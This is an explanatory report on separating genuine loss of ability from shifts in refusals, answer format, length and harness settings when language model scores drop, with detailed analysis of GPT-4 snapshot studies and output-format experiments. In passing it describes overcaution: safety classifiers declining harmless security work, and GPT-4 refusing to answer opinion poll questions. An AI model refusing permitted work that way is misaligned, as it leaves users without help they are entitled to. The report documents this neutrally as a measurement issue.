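# Telling lost ability apart from changes in refusals, length and format when a language model seems to get worse

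## What a test score contains

Companies often change the large language models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users sometimes complain afterwards that a model has got worse, and a lower test score sometimes seems to confirm this. The model may have lost ability, but it may instead be declining more requests, giving shorter answers, or putting correct answers in a format that the user's software can't read. Each of these problems needs a different fix. They also differ in how much they matter for safety, since a change in what a model will or won't do is more serious than a change in how it formats its answers.

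### The layers of a service

The service people call "the model" has several layers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) starts with the weights, the numbers that determine how likely each next token is, given the text so far. Pretraining on a huge amount of text first sets these numbers, and fine-tuning on example answers and human preferences then adjusts them. The provider adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), tools, conversation history, a rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities, and filters on inputs and outputs. The software that assembles all this is called the harness. Many services also have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

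A change in any layer can alter the replies. Anthropic's April 2026 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the company's coding tool to three causes outside the model's weights: a lower default effort setting, a harness bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt line that limited reply length.

Customers can also change a layer without noticing. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of developer documentation, a request that leaves out the effort setting runs one level lower on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Claude Opus 5. A customer who changes only the model name in such a request therefore changes two layers, the model and the effort level.

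Answers may also seem weaker because a different model wrote them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers that can decline a request before the model has written anything or partway through its reply. Harmless security work can trigger them. If the customer has turned on the fallback option, a different Claude model then answers, and later turns of the same conversation may go straight to that model for about an hour.

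For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the host is another variable. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied request logs and service measurements from late 2025. They found that hosts offering a model under the same name differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they handled errors. They argue for measuring a "service object", which includes the model variant, the provider and the time of measurement. They did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good, so the differences they found are not evidence of lost quality.

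Changes outside the weights can hide an ability but can't delete it. Fine-tuning is a harder case because it changes the weights themselves. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay on a 2023 study that many readers took as proof of GPT-4's decline, argues that capabilities come from pretraining and that fine-tuning brings them out or suppresses them. If so, a provider who only fine-tunes a model should see its behavior change a lot and its capability hardly at all. Lin counters that fine-tuning alters the same weights that hold knowledge and skill, so it can't be treated as a detachable filter on a neutral core, and that developers should check for regressions afterward. The essay's expectation is a sensible default, but a model that has only been fine-tuned may still have lost ability.

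### Capability, behavior and disposition

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". They give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He gets some vases wrong when the room is badly lit or something distracts him, but he still has the skill. For a language model, they count the prompt, the sampling rule and the content filters as background conditions, like the lighting, and only the function that the weights compute as the model itself.

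"Trying" here describes behavior and doesn't imply an inner life. An output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when the relevant part of the question changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it would also be 57 if the sum were 24 + 34, so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

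Behavior is the response to a given request under given conditions, such as the verdict Kevin gave on a particular vase in this afternoon's light. A disposition, which researchers usually call a propensity, is a stable tendency in how someone or something chooses to act. If Kevin always declines to appraise vases that have no ownership papers, whoever asks and however they put the request, that is a disposition, and it doesn't show how well he can judge porcelain. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the case of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains. One refusal doesn't establish a disposition. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that the pattern has to reappear across different questions, framings and tasks.

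A model's dispositions can lower its test score even when it has the ability the test requires. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A model can do that arithmetic perfectly and still choose badly because it is too timid or too reckless. In the usual mathematical model of test-taking, the chance of success only rises with ability. For dispositions, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely when the disposition is within a certain range and unlikely when it is above or below that range.

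### Splitting the score

Most published scores are a single number, the share of questions that the model got right. It breaks down into three factors:

score = (attempted ÷ asked) × (readable ÷ attempted) × (correct ÷ readable)

"Attempted" excludes refusals. "Readable" means the scoring program could find an answer in the reply. The middle quantities cancel, so the equation holds for any test that gives no credit for refused or unreadable replies.

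Suppose a model scores 80 on a test of 100 questions, and 60 after an update. Any of the following could have happened.

| Invented case | Attempted | Readable | Correct | Share of readable answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| It refuses 25 questions | 75 | 75 | 60 | 80% |
| 25 answers arrive in an unreadable form | 100 | 75 | 60 | 80% |
| It gets 20 more wrong | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60% |

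The headline fall is identical in all three cases. Only in the last does the model give more wrong answers than before.

A score also depends on how the test counts unreadable answers. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built on Japanese medical licensing exams, marks refusals and unreadable answers as wrong, so that no model can raise its accuracy by skipping difficult items. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, excludes unreadable answers from its scores and reports them separately. In the invented case of the 25 unreadable answers, the first convention gives 60% (60 of 100) and the second gives 80% (60 of 75). Both conventions are defensible, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other can show a decline that didn't happen or hide one that did.

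The second factor can change a lot. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) reports a test in which models that handle images and text had to describe a scene in JSON, a structured data format. Gemini 3 Flash at first produced readable output for 20.8% of items, and 9.0% of its replies met the pass mark. After a fix to how the system generated and routed output, the same model produced readable output for 99.3% of the same items, and 45.1% of its replies passed. The third factor is the pass rate divided by the readable rate, which was about 43% before the fix and about 45% after it. The score rose fivefold while the quality of the readable replies barely changed, although the first run produced few readable replies to compare.

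How many responses count as readable also depends on how strict the scorer is about format. That study collected 1,440 responses from ten models. A strict scorer, which fails any answer in the wrong form, would accept the 897 that were valid JSON, or 62%. A lenient scorer, which extracts the answer first, could repair another 269 by fixed rules and reach 81%. The rest included 81 errors from the providers' interfaces, which aren't model answers.

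*Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) gives a full breakdown of this kind. The researchers trained small models to turn pizza orders into structured records in six different notations, and sorted the result for every test order into one of four outcomes: correct, readable but wrong, unreadable, or refused. One model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 81.6% of orders right in JSON and 79.7% in a terse code of abbreviations and symbols. The terse code lost far more orders to refusals and unreadable output, but about 91% of its readable records were correct, against about 85% for JSON. Which notation is better depends on whether the café's software can ask the customer again when an order is refused or unreadable.

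Sorting replies into these categories also introduces errors. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, warns that if a test harness silently records a refusal as unreadable, it will report a formatting problem that doesn't exist. This mistake is easy to make. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request before any output, the response comes back as a normal, successful one, with empty content and the refusal recorded in a separate field. A scorer that checks only the text will miss the refusal.

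### Why length is not a fourth factor

Shorter answers are among the most visible changes in a service, but length affects a test score only through the other factors, so it doesn't need a term of its own. A correct, readable answer of five words scores the same as one of five hundred.

A model that writes out fewer steps before it answers may get more questions wrong, which lowers the third factor. It is hard to tell from the visible reply whether this has happened. Anthropic notes that Claude Fable 5.2's effort setting controls how deeply the model thinks but barely changes how long its replies are.

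Length limits can also cut answers off. Developers set a maximum number of tokens for each response, and on Claude models both the hidden working and the reply count toward it. A model that starts to think longer can therefore reach the limit before it gives an answer. In the scene-description test, 72 of the 1,440 responses were cut off this way. A cut-off answer is scored as unreadable, so longer thinking can lower the second factor.

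The remaining way a score can fall is through grading. When a person or another model judges the answers, they may favor longer replies for their appearance alone. If so, shorter replies lower the third factor even when the content is the same.

Apart from these routes, there is little sign that length itself matters. Ahmed and colleagues compared two notations of almost equal length, one in ordinary words and one in symbols, and Qwen scored 7.8 points higher with the words. Shortening a longer notation by replacing its labels with single letters lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, but another notation half as long as the original matched its accuracy. The models wrote no working before the answer, so this is evidence only about answer length.

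### Where the third factor misleads

The share of readable answers that are correct is often the best available measure of capability. Harding and Sharadin recommend a similar method, in which evaluators discard the outputs where the model wasn't trying, check how reliably it succeeds on the rest, and repeat the process under several sets of background conditions. They also caution against judging an ability from a narrow range of attempts, which is especially relevant here because the questions a model refuses or gives garbled answers to may be harder than the others.

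If 75 of the invented test's questions are easy and 25 are hard, the old version's 80 correct answers could be 72 easy ones and 8 hard ones. If the new version refuses every hard question and gets 60 of the easy ones right, its third factor is 60 out of 75, or 80%, the same as before. But accuracy on the easy questions has dropped from 96% to 80%, a real loss that the third factor doesn't show. Conversely, if the new version had refused the hard questions but kept all 72 easy answers, its third factor would have risen to 96%, making a model that had only become more reluctant to answer look more able.

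Real refusals are selective in this way. In the pizza study, between 96% and 100% of the genuine orders that Qwen refused contained a word absent from its synthetic training orders, against 81% of the orders it answered. The refused orders were the ones in which customers said thank you or mentioned a party. *JudgeSense* reports that one grading model declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test while another, given identical prompts, declined none, and it stresses that the missing verdicts are "not missing at random". Rewording the prompt could change whether a grader answered at all. Updating a model can also change which questions it answers, and therefore which questions are left to compare.

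Comparing two versions only on the questions that both answered partly solves the problem. In the example, the old version got 72 of those questions right and the new one got 60, which exposes the loss. This comparison doesn't measure ability on the refused questions. For those, *JudgeSense* supplies worst-case bounds, which assume first that every missing answer would have been wrong and then that every one would have been right. The new version refused 25 questions and got 60 of the others right, so its bounds are 60 and 85. The old score was 80, so the model's ability on the full set of questions could have fallen by as much as twenty points or risen by as much as five.

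## Comparing dated versions of the same model

The most direct way to check whether a model has got worse is to put the same questions to an older and a newer version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. For each model, they compared the March and June 2023 snapshots, which were dated versions that OpenAI offered to developers and presented as unchanging. They used the same prompts and settings for both, so a large difference in the replies most likely came from a change OpenAI made between March and June.

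GPT-4's scores fell on several of the study's eight tasks and rose on others. The models are long out of date, but the study is still the standard worked example because the score changes have different causes, and the published figures are detailed enough to tell some of those causes apart.

### Code that failed on its wrapping

For the coding test, the researchers took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and submitted each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The prompt asked for code only. GPT-4's March snapshot passed 52% of the problems and its June snapshot passed 10%. The June snapshot had started putting code fences around its programs, the marks that make a chat window display text as code. Those marks aren't valid Python, so the programs wouldn't run.

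When Chen and colleagues stripped out everything that wasn't code and resubmitted the programs, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%. Similarly, GPT-3.5's strict score fell from 22% to 2%, while its score after stripping rose from 46% to 48%.

The stripped GPT-4 scores are 26 correct programs in March and 35 in June. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual formula for error bars is unreliable with so few problems. For a single score on a test of 15 to 100 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson score interval instead. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two snapshots gives a 95% interval for the difference between them, which runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 35. That rules out a large loss of ability on easy problems but is only weak evidence of a gain.

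Because both snapshots answered the same problems, they can be compared with a sharper test, McNemar's, which uses only the problems that one version solved and the other didn't. The June snapshot solved nine more problems overall, but the two totals don't show how many it gained and lost. It could have gained nine and lost none, or gained twenty and lost eleven. Under the variant of the test that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends, the rise passes the conventional 5% threshold if the June snapshot lost five or fewer of the problems that the March snapshot had solved, and misses it otherwise.

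The code fences still mattered, because the prompt had asked for code only, and a company that fed the replies directly into its own software would have seen most of the working programs break. But a few lines of code can remove the fences, and a customer who took the 10% as a sign of lost programming skill might have switched models for no reason.

A formatting problem in the older version can make the newer one seem to have gained ability. Another of the tests used an agent, a program that lets a model search Wikipedia over several steps before it answers. GPT-4's score on the agent's 7,405 questions rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. One question was whether the politicians Philip Cortez and Julian Castro were Democrats or Republicans. The March snapshot worked out that both were Democrats but didn't write this in the format the agent's parser required, so the agent returned an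 error message.

The 1.2% can't be a fair measure of what the March snapshot could do, since GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored 22.8% with the same agent in the same month. Chen and colleagues give the parsing failures as one explanation for the rise. Without a rescoring like the one they did for code, we can't tell how much of the rise was real improvement. Experiments that vary only the format on a fixed model can isolate the effect of format.

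### Working that the newer version left out

A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Chen and colleagues wrote 500 questions that each asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval. They asked each snapshot every question twice, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

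| GPT-4's accuracy on happy numbers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt requested step-by-step work | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Prompt did not request it | 27.0% | 32.0% |

The fall appears only in the first row. With an instruction to show working in the prompt, the March snapshot's replies averaged 2,163.5 characters and the June snapshot's averaged 10.0, because the June snapshot gave only a number without the working.

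Neither snapshot could count happy numbers reliably without writing out the steps, and the June snapshot wrote almost none, so the table doesn't show whether it could still do the task with the steps written out. Its 35.2% accuracy isn't evidence of surviving skill either, because it usually answered that the interval contained one happy number. About one number in seven in this range is happy, and the intervals were six to ten numbers long, so answering "one" every time would be right on roughly a third of the questions.

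GPT-3.5 changed in the other direction. Its replies grew by more than 60% and its accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, although some of the longer replies hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Both results suggest the amount of written working mattered a great deal on this task, but other things may also have changed between the snapshots. Experiments that change only length or effort on one model are better evidence of its effect.

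### Opinions that the newer version wouldn't give

The study also used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June. When asked whether the United States would be more or less important in the world in thirty years, the March snapshot chose "less important". The June snapshot replied that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

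These questions have no correct answers, so the score is only a response rate, the first of the three factors in a test score. A fall of 75 points is therefore no evidence about ability, however dramatic it looks on a chart next to the math and coding results.

Whether a change in a model's behavior is for the worse depends on what the provider wanted. Between March and June, GPT-4's rate of direct answers to 100 sensitive questions, such as a request for illegal ways to make money, fell from 21% to 5%. The researchers had chosen questions that models aren't supposed to answer, so they counted this fall as a gain in safety. In March, GPT-4 might explain a refusal in a paragraph, but in June it apologized in a single sentence. Part of the drop in its average reply length on these questions therefore came from a change in how it refused.

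### Prime numbers and the default answer

The study's most famous result came from the first version of the paper, in which the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 answered 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June. A test like this can't distinguish a model that checks for primes from one that always answers yes. The researchers later added 500 composite numbers, which have factors other than 1 and themselves. On the balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

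Their breakdown of the answers shows what happened:

| GPT-4's accuracy | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June snapshot called nearly every number composite. On a test that is half composites, always giving that answer scores 50%, so the snapshot's 51.1% means that it was hardly distinguishing primes from composites at all. The 2.4% on the original test was therefore misleading. Random guessing would have scored about 50% there, and the snapshot scored far lower because its default answer had changed, not because it was worse than chance at telling primes from composites.

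In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that GPT-4 didn't lose the ability to identify primes, because it had little of that ability to begin with. Responding to the primes-only version, they tested the models on 500 composites. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. They also found that the March version listed the possible divisors in its working and then, without doing the divisions, said that none of them divided the number. In their view, all the models were guessing. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that fine-tuning on data with more composites and fewer primes could have changed the default answer from "prime" to "composite".

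Chen and colleagues judged the March snapshot more favorably. They read its working for eight randomly sampled numbers and found the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven. Their published transcripts offer some support for both sides. For 9241, the March snapshot divided by every prime up to 89 and wrote down most of the results. For 19997, it only asserted the result in one run but did the divisions in another. For 4323, it wrongly claimed that dividing by 3 left a remainder, and so called a composite number prime.

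The two teams also used very different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. A model that could spot only composites with small factors would do fairly well on Chen and colleagues' set and terribly on Narayanan and Kapoor's, so the two teams' March results don't contradict each other.

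About two-thirds of the composites in that range are easy to spot because they end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called all of those composite and every other number prime, without dividing, would score about 84% on the balanced test, the same as the March snapshot. This doesn't prove that the snapshot worked that way, and the transcripts show that it sometimes did more, but the score alone is no evidence that it could test for primes beyond checking the last digit.

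Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these results don't show a lost capability. Their stronger claim, that the snapshots were equally bad, holds for hard composites but not for the balanced test, where the March snapshot clearly did something useful that the June one didn't. As with the happy numbers, the most likely explanation is that the June snapshot didn't write out the steps when asked. With a request for step-by-step work, the March snapshot's replies averaged 638.3 characters and the June snapshot's 3.9, about the length of "[No]". Without that request, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June snapshot 51.0%, a much smaller gap.

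### Changed answers and changed accuracy

Two versions can get the same score while answering many questions differently. Suppose that, out of N questions, an update turns L right answers wrong, turns G wrong answers right, and replaces W wrong answers with different wrong ones. Then:

change in accuracy = (G − L) ÷ N

share of answers changed = (G + L + W) ÷ N

Gains and losses cancel in the first formula but add up in the second. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls the answers counted in L "negative flips" and points out that they can occur even when the overall score improves. A customer whose work depends on those questions has a valid complaint regardless of how the average score changed.

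A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same between versions even when many of its answers change. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy went from 54.3% to 54.7%, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

However, a count of changed answers needs a baseline, because a model's answers also vary when nobody has updated it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions, then repeated them with only the labels on the answer options changed. The model got 39 right each time, but eleven answers changed, with five going from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompts exactly also changed four answers, so the count of eleven overstates the effect of the new labels.

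Chen and colleagues measured a baseline of this kind for GPT-3.5 on the opinion questions. Two runs of the March snapshot differed in 2.8% of their answers, and two runs of the June snapshot differed in 7.0%. Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of answers differed. This is good evidence that the update altered GPT-3.5's stated opinions, even though its response rate hardly changed.

A repeat run on the same day can still miss some of the noise, because the software for many open models automatically puts the current date in the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only that date for six open models on four benchmarks, using settings that gave identical output on an exact repeat. Across the combinations of model and benchmark, moving between two plausible dates switched a median of 6.6% of questions between right and wrong, while overall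 accuracy typically moved about 2 points. Someone who tests an old version in March and a new one in June may therefore see a few percent of answers flip because the date in the prompt changed.

A difference in scores can also disappear on retesting. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models would reject mechanics problems with physically impossible conditions. In two comparisons, a newer version rejected more of these problems than an older version of the same model. Both gaps remained when the researchers counted only problems whose solvable counterparts both versions had solved. When they ran the tests again, only one gap reappeared.

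### The medical exam

Of the results in the 2023 study, GPT-4's drop on the same medical exam looks most like lost ability. Its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% on 340 questions, and 12.2% of its answers changed. The questions are multiple choice with correct answers, and the study reports no rise in refusals or formatting errors that would account for the fall.

The June snapshot got about 14 fewer questions right and changed about 41 answers, so it lost at most about 27 questions and gained at most about 13. If the update had been equally likely to help or hurt on each question, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The same net loss with fewer changes between right and wrong would be even rarer. The drop is probably more than noise in the answers. But the study compared two models on eight tasks, and one such result among sixteen comparisons isn't surprising.

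Shorter working may be a cause here too, but the evidence conflicts. Chen and colleagues write that GPT-4's replies to the exam became much shorter, but their chart shows average lengths of 58.5 characters for March and 57.7 for June. If the chart is right, both snapshots mostly gave bare answers despite an instruction to think step by step, so a loss of visible working can't explain the fall.

Comparing two snapshots can show that the newer one did worse on certain questions with a certain prompt, but not why, because an update may change knowledge, reasoning habits and sensitivity to wording at once. A small shift in how the model responds to that prompt would be enough to explain the fall on the exam. When Zahran and colleagues looked for the pair of plausible dates that differed most, they found a median accuracy gap of 6.2 points, which is larger than that fall. However, their models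 were much smaller, and each of their tests had only 96 questions.

Outsiders also have to trust that a version name still refers to the same model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test of one dated snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, run twice with identical prompts. The researchers couldn't see what was running under that name, so they decided to report any difference only as a change in the responses returned under it.

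The comparison of GPT-4 snapshots on the medical exam lacked a follow-up on the questions whose results changed. Chen and colleagues released their prompts and the models' replies in a public repository, *LLM Drifts*, so anyone can list the questions that the March snapshot got right and the June snapshot got wrong. Asking the June snapshot those questions again, several times and in different words, would have shown whether it could still answer them correctly. But OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months at the time, so there was little opportunity to do this.

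## Experiments that change only the output format

Researchers isolate the effect of format by asking the same model the same questions and changing only the form of reply they request.

A required format can lower a score in two ways. The model may reach the right answer but write it in a form the scoring program can't read. Or producing the format may make the model reason worse, so that its answers are wrong and a better scoring program won't help.

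### How a scoring program finds the answer

A typical scoring program first removes formatting from the reply, such as code fences or bold marks. It then finds the answer, converts it to a standard form so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal, and compares it with the answer key. A strict scorer skips most of these steps, while a lenient one tries several ways of finding the answer in turn. For example, it might look for an "answer" field in a JSON record and, if there is no valid record, take the last number in the reply. The parse rate, the second factor in a test score, is the share of attempted answers that the scorer can read.

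The choice of scorer can matter even for the strongest models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the 2026 problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. None of the models could have seen these problems in training. Most tasks called for a list of answers, and the scorer compared the lists with the key by position, so one missing line could make every later answer count as wrong. The researchers scored the same replies before and after a light repair that fixed faults such as item labels left in the answers or a whole list written on one line.

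| Model | Tasks with the right line format before repair | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.9% | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.4% | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 14.3% | 2.5 | 10.6 |

The scores combine exact matches with partial credit for overlapping characters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Gemini before the repair and lower afterwards. The top three models in the table had the right line format equally often, yet the repair added 14 points to one and nothing to another. A model with a high parse rate can therefore still lose many points to formatting.

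Members of the olympiad's jury gave Opus 79.5 and Gemini 60.5, closer to the repaired scores than to the original ones. This is only a loose check, because they also gave marks for explanations. The repair couldn't fix empty answers.

Errors in extracting answers can also look like an effect of format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, with and without a required format. They first scored the mathematics with fixed rules, which marked "10%" wrong when the key was 10, and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" wrong when the key listed only the three numbers.

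The scoring rules missed correct answers in about 3% of free-form replies but in more than 10% of replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. When the researchers instead had a language model compare each reply with the answer key, the average loss on mathematics from requiring a format fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring rules.

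Lenient rules can also mark a wrong answer correct. The fixed rules accepted one reply whose final answer was 1 because the right answer, −2, appeared earlier in the text. Errors of this kind occurred in about one reply in a thousand.

Whether a study finds an effect can depend on how it treats unreadable replies. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyzed the same replies from several small models in two ways. When they kept only the questions on which Phi-3.5-mini had produced valid JSON, its accuracy was 91.9% in free text and 88.9% in JSON, a gap that could be chance. When they kept every question and counted invalid JSON as wrong, the figures were 87.9% and 71.1%. This second gap is far too large to be chance, but it mixes bad formatting with bad answers. The first method seems to discard harder questions,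 since in six of nine comparisons the small models' free-text answers were more accurate on the kept questions than on the full set.

### When the format costs accuracy

Constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the required format. Lee and colleagues found that it raised the share of valid replies across six open-weight models from 55.7% to 92.2%. Under lenient scoring, the models' accuracy with a required format was 57.3% without constrained decoding and 55.7% with it, compared with 61.5% when they could answer freely. Unreadable answers were therefore not the whole problem.

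But a prompt that specifies a format often asks for other things too. It may be longer, and it may require extra fields that the model has to fill in. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) separated these influences by giving four models the same 100 problems, from the hardest level of a competition mathematics benchmark, under four different prompts. One was a short request for step-by-step reasoning and a number. The JSON prompt required a record with more than a dozen fields, including a restatement of the problem, every known value with its unit, a strategy, a check on each step and an alternative method. The XML prompt required the same content in XML. The control prompt asked for the same restatement, values, strategy and checks in ordinary prose.

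| Accuracy on hard mathematics | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

Sonnet's score hardly changed. Haiku lost 8 points when it had to do the extra work in prose, and another 28 when it had to do that work in JSON. GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 points and then another 19. XML lowered scores about as much as JSON did, so the drop isn't specific to JSON's syntax.

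Fan's report of no parse failures doesn't rule out unreadable answers as an explanation. When the scorer couldn't read the JSON, it took the last number in the reply, and almost any half-finished solution contains a number. 49 of Haiku's JSON replies (49%) hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and 45 of those were scored as wrong. A scorer without the fallback would probably have reported most of them as unreadable.

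With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Haiku's JSON score rose to 81.7%, and with 8,192 it reached 84.0%. The smaller token limit therefore accounts for all but about 5 of the 36 points Haiku lost. The 84.0% is higher than the 80.7% Haiku scored with detailed prose under the smaller limit, so there is little sign that JSON made Haiku worse at mathematics.

GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence that a format can harm reasoning. None of its JSON replies hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan examined 25 problems that the model solved with free reasoning but failed in JSON. It skipped necessary reasoning in eight, took a wrong approach in eight and made arithmetic errors in seven. Fan argues that writing a valid record competes with reasoning for the model's limited capacity. The results fit that explanation, but nobody examined the models' internals to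 confirm it.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If models lose accuracy because they have to reason and format at the same time, separating the two should help. Fan told the models to solve each problem in prose and then write a JSON record at the end of the same reply. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for free reasoning in the same set of runs, so it recovered about 80% of the loss. GPT-4o-mini recovered about 87%.

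The new prompt also asked for a much smaller record, which may explain much of the recovery. In another of Fan's tests, Haiku scored 86.0% when it filled in a medium-sized record while reasoning, the same as its free-reasoning score in that test. The smaller record might therefore have restored Haiku's score even if it hadn't reasoned first. The order probably did matter for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 47.1% with the medium record and 56.7% when it reasoned first.

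Lee and colleagues separated answering from formatting more completely by using two requests. In the first, the model answered with no mention of format, and in the second it converted its answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy over the one-step version in 42 of 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and worsened it in two. On mathematics, average scores returned to within about three points of free-form accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, several models scored well above their free-form results, so the conversion step must sometimes have worked as a second attempt at the question, and not all of that gain should be counted as recovered ability.

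Models that reason privately before they reply already work in this order. When Lee and colleagues turned on this hidden reasoning, most of the loss on reasoning tasks disappeared, but the loss on writing tasks remained. Yuan and colleagues found no significant effect of format on OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, on the three tasks they tested.

A developer's choice of interface can also keep a model from writing out its reasoning. On the hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% when it could reason freely and 51% in its provider's JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields. It scored 10% when Fan forced it to reply with a tool call, a message that passes values to software. The forced calls usually contained an answer and no working. A company that switched to forced tool calls might think the model had lost most of its mathematical ability.

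### Why the studies disagree

Lee and colleagues call the accuracy lost to a required format the "format tax". All six open-weight models in their study lost between 1 and 7 points on average when the prompt merely asked for a format. Three recent closed models, including Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average. Yuan and colleagues reported no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. However, Fan found a loss of 36 points for Haiku and 12 for GPT-4o.

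The two Haiku results are fairly easy to reconcile. Lee and colleagues asked for a record with two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, and allowed 8,192 tokens. When Fan used a similar two-field record, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-reasoning score. The large loss occurred only with both the long record and the tight token limit.

The 43 out of 48 results that showed no significant effect come from only 24 comparisons. Yuan and colleagues tested eight tasks in three formats and counted each comparison twice, at two thresholds of statistical significance. Format had a significant effect in two of the 24 at the 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about one, and in three at the 10% threshold, where chance would produce about two. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that format had no effect, especially in a small test. One task had only 40 questions,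 and GPT-4o's accuracy on it was 25% in free text and 33% in JSON.

Task difficulty may explain why the findings differ. When a task is easy for a model, it may have capacity to spare for the format. GPT-4o scored 94% or more in free text on three of Yuan and colleagues' eight tasks. Both studies included grade-school mathematics, and neither found a significant effect of format on GPT-4o there. Fan found that GPT-4o lost 12 points on the hard problems, where it got only 56% right with free reasoning.

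Fan tested this idea across four models and four harder benchmarks. Models that scored lower on the other benchmarks tended to lose more under JSON, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 across the 16 model-benchmark pairs. A task can also be too hard for format to matter. Claude Opus 4.7 got about 29% of 500 very difficult problems right, with almost no difference between free reasoning and JSON.

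By this account, even a very strong model should lose some accuracy on problems near its limit. Opus 4.7 solved 128 of 133 competition mathematics problems (96.2%) with free reasoning and 121 (91.0%) in JSON. It solved ten problems only with free reasoning and three only in JSON, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 9% of the time. A fall of 4 points on 198 science questions was also inconclusive. The drop is statistically significant when the two sets are pooled, but Fan labels that analysis exploratory, and the drop is no longer significant when the 500 very difficult problems are added. JSON may well reduce Opus's accuracy slightly, but these tests are too small to establish it.

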